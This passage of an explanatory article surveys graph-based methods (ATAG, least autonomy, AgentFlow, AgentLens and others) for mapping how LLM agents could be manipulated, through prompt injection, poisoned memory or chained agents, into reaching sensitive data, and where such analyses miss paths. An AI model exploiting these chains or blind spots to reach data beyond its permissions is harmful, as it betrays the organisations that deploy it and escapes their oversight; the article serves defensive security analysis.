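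Further facts cover which language model each agent uses, that model's known weaknesses, and any missing safeguards. Under one rule, an outsider can manipulate an agent if the agent takes requests from users, its model has a certain weakness, and nothing checks the incoming text. Under another, the manipulation spreads to a second agent if the two communicate, the second agent's model has a related weakness, and the second agent can use the internet. MulVAL links these rules just as it links attacks on a network.

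Software flaws have long had a standard public catalogue, but Gandhi and colleagues found no equivalent for language models, so they started one. They compiled 44 records, covering 37 model versions, from three papers and their own experiments. Each record describes an attack, the model it worked on, the kind of tool involved and, where known, how often it succeeded.

That is barely more than one record per model version, and the gaps affect the results because the published rules produce no findings about an agent without a recorded weakness. An agent whose model has no records would look safe, and a company could make paths disappear from its graph by switching to a model nobody had tested. Safeguards raise a similar problem. A rule that applies only when a safeguard is missing stops applying once someone records that the safeguard exists, even if it often fails.

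Gandhi and colleagues tried ATAG on two applications, both of which used the model GPT-4o-mini:

- **A trip planner** with three agents in a row. One works out what the traveller wants, another researches the destination, and the last writes the itinerary. The graph showed how someone could manipulate the first agent and end up with false information in the itinerary.
- **An email responder** with five agents, one of which assigns work to the others. The graph showed how an incoming email could lead the application to reveal private information from the mailbox.

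ATAG's graphs included every attack that the researchers carried out on the two applications. This shows that MulVAL's rules can describe paths that run through several agents, but it is much weaker evidence that ATAG would find an attack nobody had thought of, because the published rules describe the same two kinds of attack used in the test. The researchers give no rates for false alarms or missed paths, and they leave larger applications to future work.

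### Least autonomy

Parisel's least autonomy method examines how much of an organisation an agent's permissions connect, including the permissions of other agents it might influence. The method doesn't require a list of model weaknesses.

The organisation arranges its resources in a tree, for example with the whole company at the top, followed by divisions, teams, and individual files and systems. If the smallest part of the organisation that contains two resources is *D* levels below the top, the distance between them is 2^−(2*D*+1), multiplied by a number from 1 to 2 that depends on how sensitive they are.

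At the invented company, the build script and the template might both belong to the builds team, two levels below the top, so the distance between them is 2⁻⁵, or about 0.03. The customer records belong to another division, so only the company as a whole contains both the script and the records. The basic distance between those two is 2⁻¹, or 0.5, and a sensitivity multiplier of 1.75 for the records raises it to 0.875.

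When one agent can pass information to another, Parisel links them only if the greatest distance between what the first writes and what the second reads is at least the organisation's threshold. To apply this to the build script, an analyst would have to count the build service as an agent. The coding agent writes the script, and the service reads both the script and the records, so the greatest distance is 0.875. If the threshold is 0.5, the program links them. It then treats everything the service can do, including reading the records, as within the coding agent's reach.

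A system satisfies least autonomy if no agent's reach spans more than a set distance, someone has approved every link, and no agents form a forbidden combination. In one forbidden combination, an agent that needs approval can influence the agent that gives it. In another, the approving agent can influence the agent that uses the access. In Parisel's worked example of ten fictional agents, both combinations occur among agents that stay within their individual limits, so a review that measured only each agent's reach would have missed both.

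The paper proves two modest results about these calculations, neither of which shows that a system is safe. First, the distance between two resources is never greater than the larger of their distances from any third resource. Second, if the program has found a forbidden combination, it will still find it after the threshold is lowered or more agents are added to the group.

The results also assume that the organisation has described its resources, sensitivity levels and approval rules correctly, and Parisel leaves methods for checking this to others. The model doesn't represent time, conditional approvals or delays in removing a permission. The distance between reading a file and deleting it is zero because both actions involve the same file. Parisel gives a worked example but no test on a real organisation.

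The threshold can also hide a path made of short links, though the paper gives no such example. Suppose the coding agent can edit only the template, a formatting program turns the template into the build script, and the build service runs the script and can read the records. If the analyst counts both programs as agents, the link from the formatting program to the service spans 0.875 and stays in the graph. But the link from the coding agent to the formatting program spans 0, because both use the same template. A threshold of 0.5 removes that link, so the coding agent appears unable to reach the records. A threshold of zero would keep every link, but people would have many more to review.

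### Reading the agent's code

Both ATAG and Parisel's method need someone to describe the agents first. Other researchers have written programs that extract much of this description from source code.

*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,399 agent projects from GitHub with a program that maps which agents can use which tools, how agents hand work to one another, and where someone has to approve an action. The program usually took about 14 seconds per project. It flagged 238 projects in which untrusted text could reach a powerful tool, such as one that sends messages or runs code.

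Two of the researchers checked 100 of these reports by hand and agreed with 73. Most of the other 27 described real paths, but to tools less dangerous than the program had assumed, such as ones that could only read a database. They also checked 100 unflagged agents with powerful tools and found that the program had missed risks in nine. If such agents greatly outnumber the flagged ones, a 9% error rate could leave many risks undetected. The program often missed risks when developers had written their own code for running commands or connecting tools. It also doesn't cover general agent products such as Claude Code.

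A path to a powerful tool is not necessarily a flaw. In *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui (2026) used another program to find 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 collections of agent software, and tried to reproduce 22 behaviours. One was a confirmed vulnerability and another was awaiting disclosure. The other 20 had safeguards and did not count as vulnerabilities under the conditions Cui tested. The 22 were not a random sample, so these figures don't give an overall false-alarm rate, but they show why someone has to examine the paths found in a graph.

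Cui's program doesn't work out which account an agent will run under or what permissions that account will have. This is a serious gap for the build-script company, because the coding agent's source code would be the same whether or not the build service could read the key. No analysis of that code alone could find the path. Code analysis can list the agent's tools, but the company has to add the permissions of everything those tools can affect.

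### AgentLens

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines a graph with live tests. Its program maps an agent's components and how they pass control and data to one another, then marks possible weaknesses and existing safeguards. It searches for paths from places where outside content enters the agent to sensitive operations, such as running commands or changing files. It then runs the agent on realistic tasks to test whether each path works.

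The researchers used AgentLens on five popular open-source agents, all of which help people write software.

| Agent | Possible weak points | Candidate paths | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 60 | 19 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 83 | 12 | 6 |
| Goose | 303 | 12 | 12 |
| Cline | 58 | 16 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 31 | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 535 | 70 | 44 |

The graph narrowed 535 possible weak points to 70 paths, and testing confirmed 44 vulnerabilities. Goose had more than half of the weak points but only 12 of the paths, so counting weak points would have been a poor way to locate the problems. The process took about 40 minutes per agent. Twelve of the vulnerabilities are now listed in the public catalogue of software flaws.

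Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in these five agents, so the table can't show how many AgentLens missed. To estimate this, Lv and colleagues tested it on 20 known flaws in OpenClaw, another open-source agent. AgentLens found 15, with no false alarms. The underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6, found at most two without AgentLens, which suggests that the results didn't come simply from public reports the model had memorized. With only 20 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%, even if the cases were a random sample.

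In a separate test on Aider, AgentLens found fewer vulnerabilities when the researchers removed the graph's paths, and also when they removed the multi-step tasks from the live tests. The language model apparently needed the graph to find the paths and the tasks to reach the right point in the agent's work. The results may not carry over to agents that do other kinds of work. AgentLens examines flaws in an agent's software, so a company would still have to check the permissions it gives that agent.

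### Where the answers become less useful

Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Parisel's method compares at most *n*(*n* − 1)*m*² pairs of actions for *n* agents with *m* actions each. For 100 agents with 50 actions each, that is about 25 million comparisons, which a modern computer can do quickly. The question is also decidable because the list of actions is fixed. A more serious problem is that the answer can be too broad to help or can leave out something important.

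General tools make the graph's results too broad. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) explains that access to files or to a tool that runs code gives an agent abilities far beyond producing text, and that broad or long-lasting permissions increase the risk. A graph therefore seems less informative as the agent's tools become more general, although the survey doesn't discuss graphs. Suppose the invented company has 300 systems and data stores. A graph might show that an agent with four narrow tools can reach 12 of them, and that an agent with a command line, a browser and a developer's account can reach 280. The second result may well be correct, but it does little to help the company decide what to fix first.

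A single credential can have a similar effect. In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a user gives a coding assistant an older type of GitHub access token with broad permissions. The assistant can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, on every repository the user can open. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools.

Ordinary permission graphs leave out the links that text creates. Chu attributes all the documented attacks on agents' tool use in the survey to one design problem: tool output enters the agent's planning with no label to show that it came from an untrusted source. Chu classified the papers alone, so another reader might find more than one cause. If text can direct an agent, anyone who can write something the agent reads may be able to influence it. When 20 agents can all read and write in one shared folder, the folder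 creates 380 possible links, because each agent might influence the other 19. Anyone who publishes a web page could have a link to an agent that reads the open web.

Instructions can also come from files that are supposed to contain them. *SkillScope* (2026) analyses skills, which are packages of written instructions and code that an agent can load, and its graph includes steps from both. A graph that covered only the code would miss actions specified in the written instructions.

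If an agent has long-term memory, an access path can start weeks before it ends. Chu describes how an agent may store text from outside in that memory during one task and act on it in another. The log of each task can look normal, but a graph can show the path if it lists the memory as something the agent both writes and reads, which ATAG's facts allow.

The inventory usually omits other organisations' systems, as OpenAI's omitted Hugging Face's. Parkinson and colleagues explicitly exclude undeclared credentials and channels. A company could ask its suppliers to list the logins and connections on their side, but it could hardly ask the operator of every website an agent might visit.

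Permissions can also change while an agent is working. A general-purpose agent may need to read one repository for its first task, edit it for the next, and then use a different repository. Parkinson and colleagues argue that a fixed set of permissions broad enough for all its tasks will often be broader than each task needs. If the company instead grants permissions only when the agent needs them, the graph may be out of date within hours. A program can easily recompute it, but only if the program receives every permission change.

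Recalculating the graph can't add specific entries for unknown flaws. A company also can't assume its graph includes every known flaw, because AgentLens missed a quarter of the OpenClaw flaws even though they were already public.

### Assuming the worst

Worst-case assumptions can cover many flaws a company doesn't know about, but they also cause false alarms. Besides assuming an agent controls any program whose input it can change, the company could assume an agent with an open internet connection can reach any outside system. The connection itself then appears as a conflict, and the company has to close it or accept the risk.

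Parkinson and colleagues adopt an even cruder rule about combinations, a published guideline that an agent should not combine three things in one session: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and the ability to send data out or change something. Their proposed system gives an agent temporary permissions, each of which uses up part of a budget. The amount used is multiplied by 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion of a forbidden combination the agent already has. The multiplier is 1.5 when the agent has one of the three and 3 when it has two, but the system always refuses the third.

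The system keeps counting access to sensitive data after the permission expires, because the agent may still remember what it read. It stops counting that access only when the session ends and the company discards the agent's memory of the session. The proposal is untested, and Parkinson and colleagues say that how well it would work is an open question.

The build-script company would have to apply this rule to what the agent can reach, not just to the permissions it holds. Suppose the coding agent reads bug reports from the public and can edit the build script. That gives it two of the three things, which the rule allows. But before the company replaced the key, the agent could also get sensitive data through the build service. The company would have missed this if it had checked only the agent's own permissions instead of its computed reach.

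Worst-case assumptions can also help with temporary permissions. Parkinson and colleagues have the agent's owner set an outer limit on the permissions the agent may ever receive. A company could compute the graph as if the agent held every permission within that limit, so the graph would stay valid as permissions were granted and revoked. The company would have to recompute it if the limit, other systems or other agents changed. The graph would include some combinations of permissions that the agent never holds at the same time, which would cause false alarms but not missed paths.

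### Fewer general tools

A company can often make the graph more informative by giving the agent narrower tools. In the GitHub example, a token that could only read one repository would have prevented the reported attack. But Parkinson and colleagues note that if the user next asks the agent to fix a failing build, it will need to write code, which the same restriction would prevent.

Asking a person to approve each extra permission is a weak solution. Parkinson and colleagues report that users of one company's coding agent approved 93% of its requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but people who nearly always say yes may not notice a harmful one.

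When an agent needs a command line, the company can restrict the account it runs under and the network connections it can use. The analyst can then describe the account and connections in the graph, which are far fewer than the possible commands and which the company should already have on record. If the account can't read a key and has no connection to a payroll system, no command will get the agent to either one unless it finds a flaw or another program to act for it.

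### Testing alongside the graph

Live tests can show which paths in a graph actually work. AgentLens already combines graphs with live tests, and Wang and colleagues suggest using AgentFlow's graph to choose which paths to test. Testing makes worst-case assumptions more practical because testers can set aside some of the false alarms. But one agent's failure to use a path isn't enough reason to remove it, because even the same model can produce different results. In five runs on Aider with the same graph, AgentLens found seven vulnerabilities in some runs and eight in others.

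Tests can also reveal steps missing from the graph. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) describes a graph that combines a record of what an agent can do, made before it starts, with a record of what it does during a run. The researchers tried it on attack scenarios they reproduced in OpenClaw. An auditor uses the combined graph to trace how an attack moved through the agent, but a company could also use such records to look for actions its original graph didn't include.

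Suppose the build-script company runs its coding agent on a copy of the build system, and the agent finds the service's key in a log file. The company's graph is missing this step, so the analyst can add a general rule that anyone who can read a service's logs may learn its keys, then repeat the calculation for every agent and employee. If the support agent can also read those logs, the new graph will show that it has the same path, even though nobody has tested that agent.
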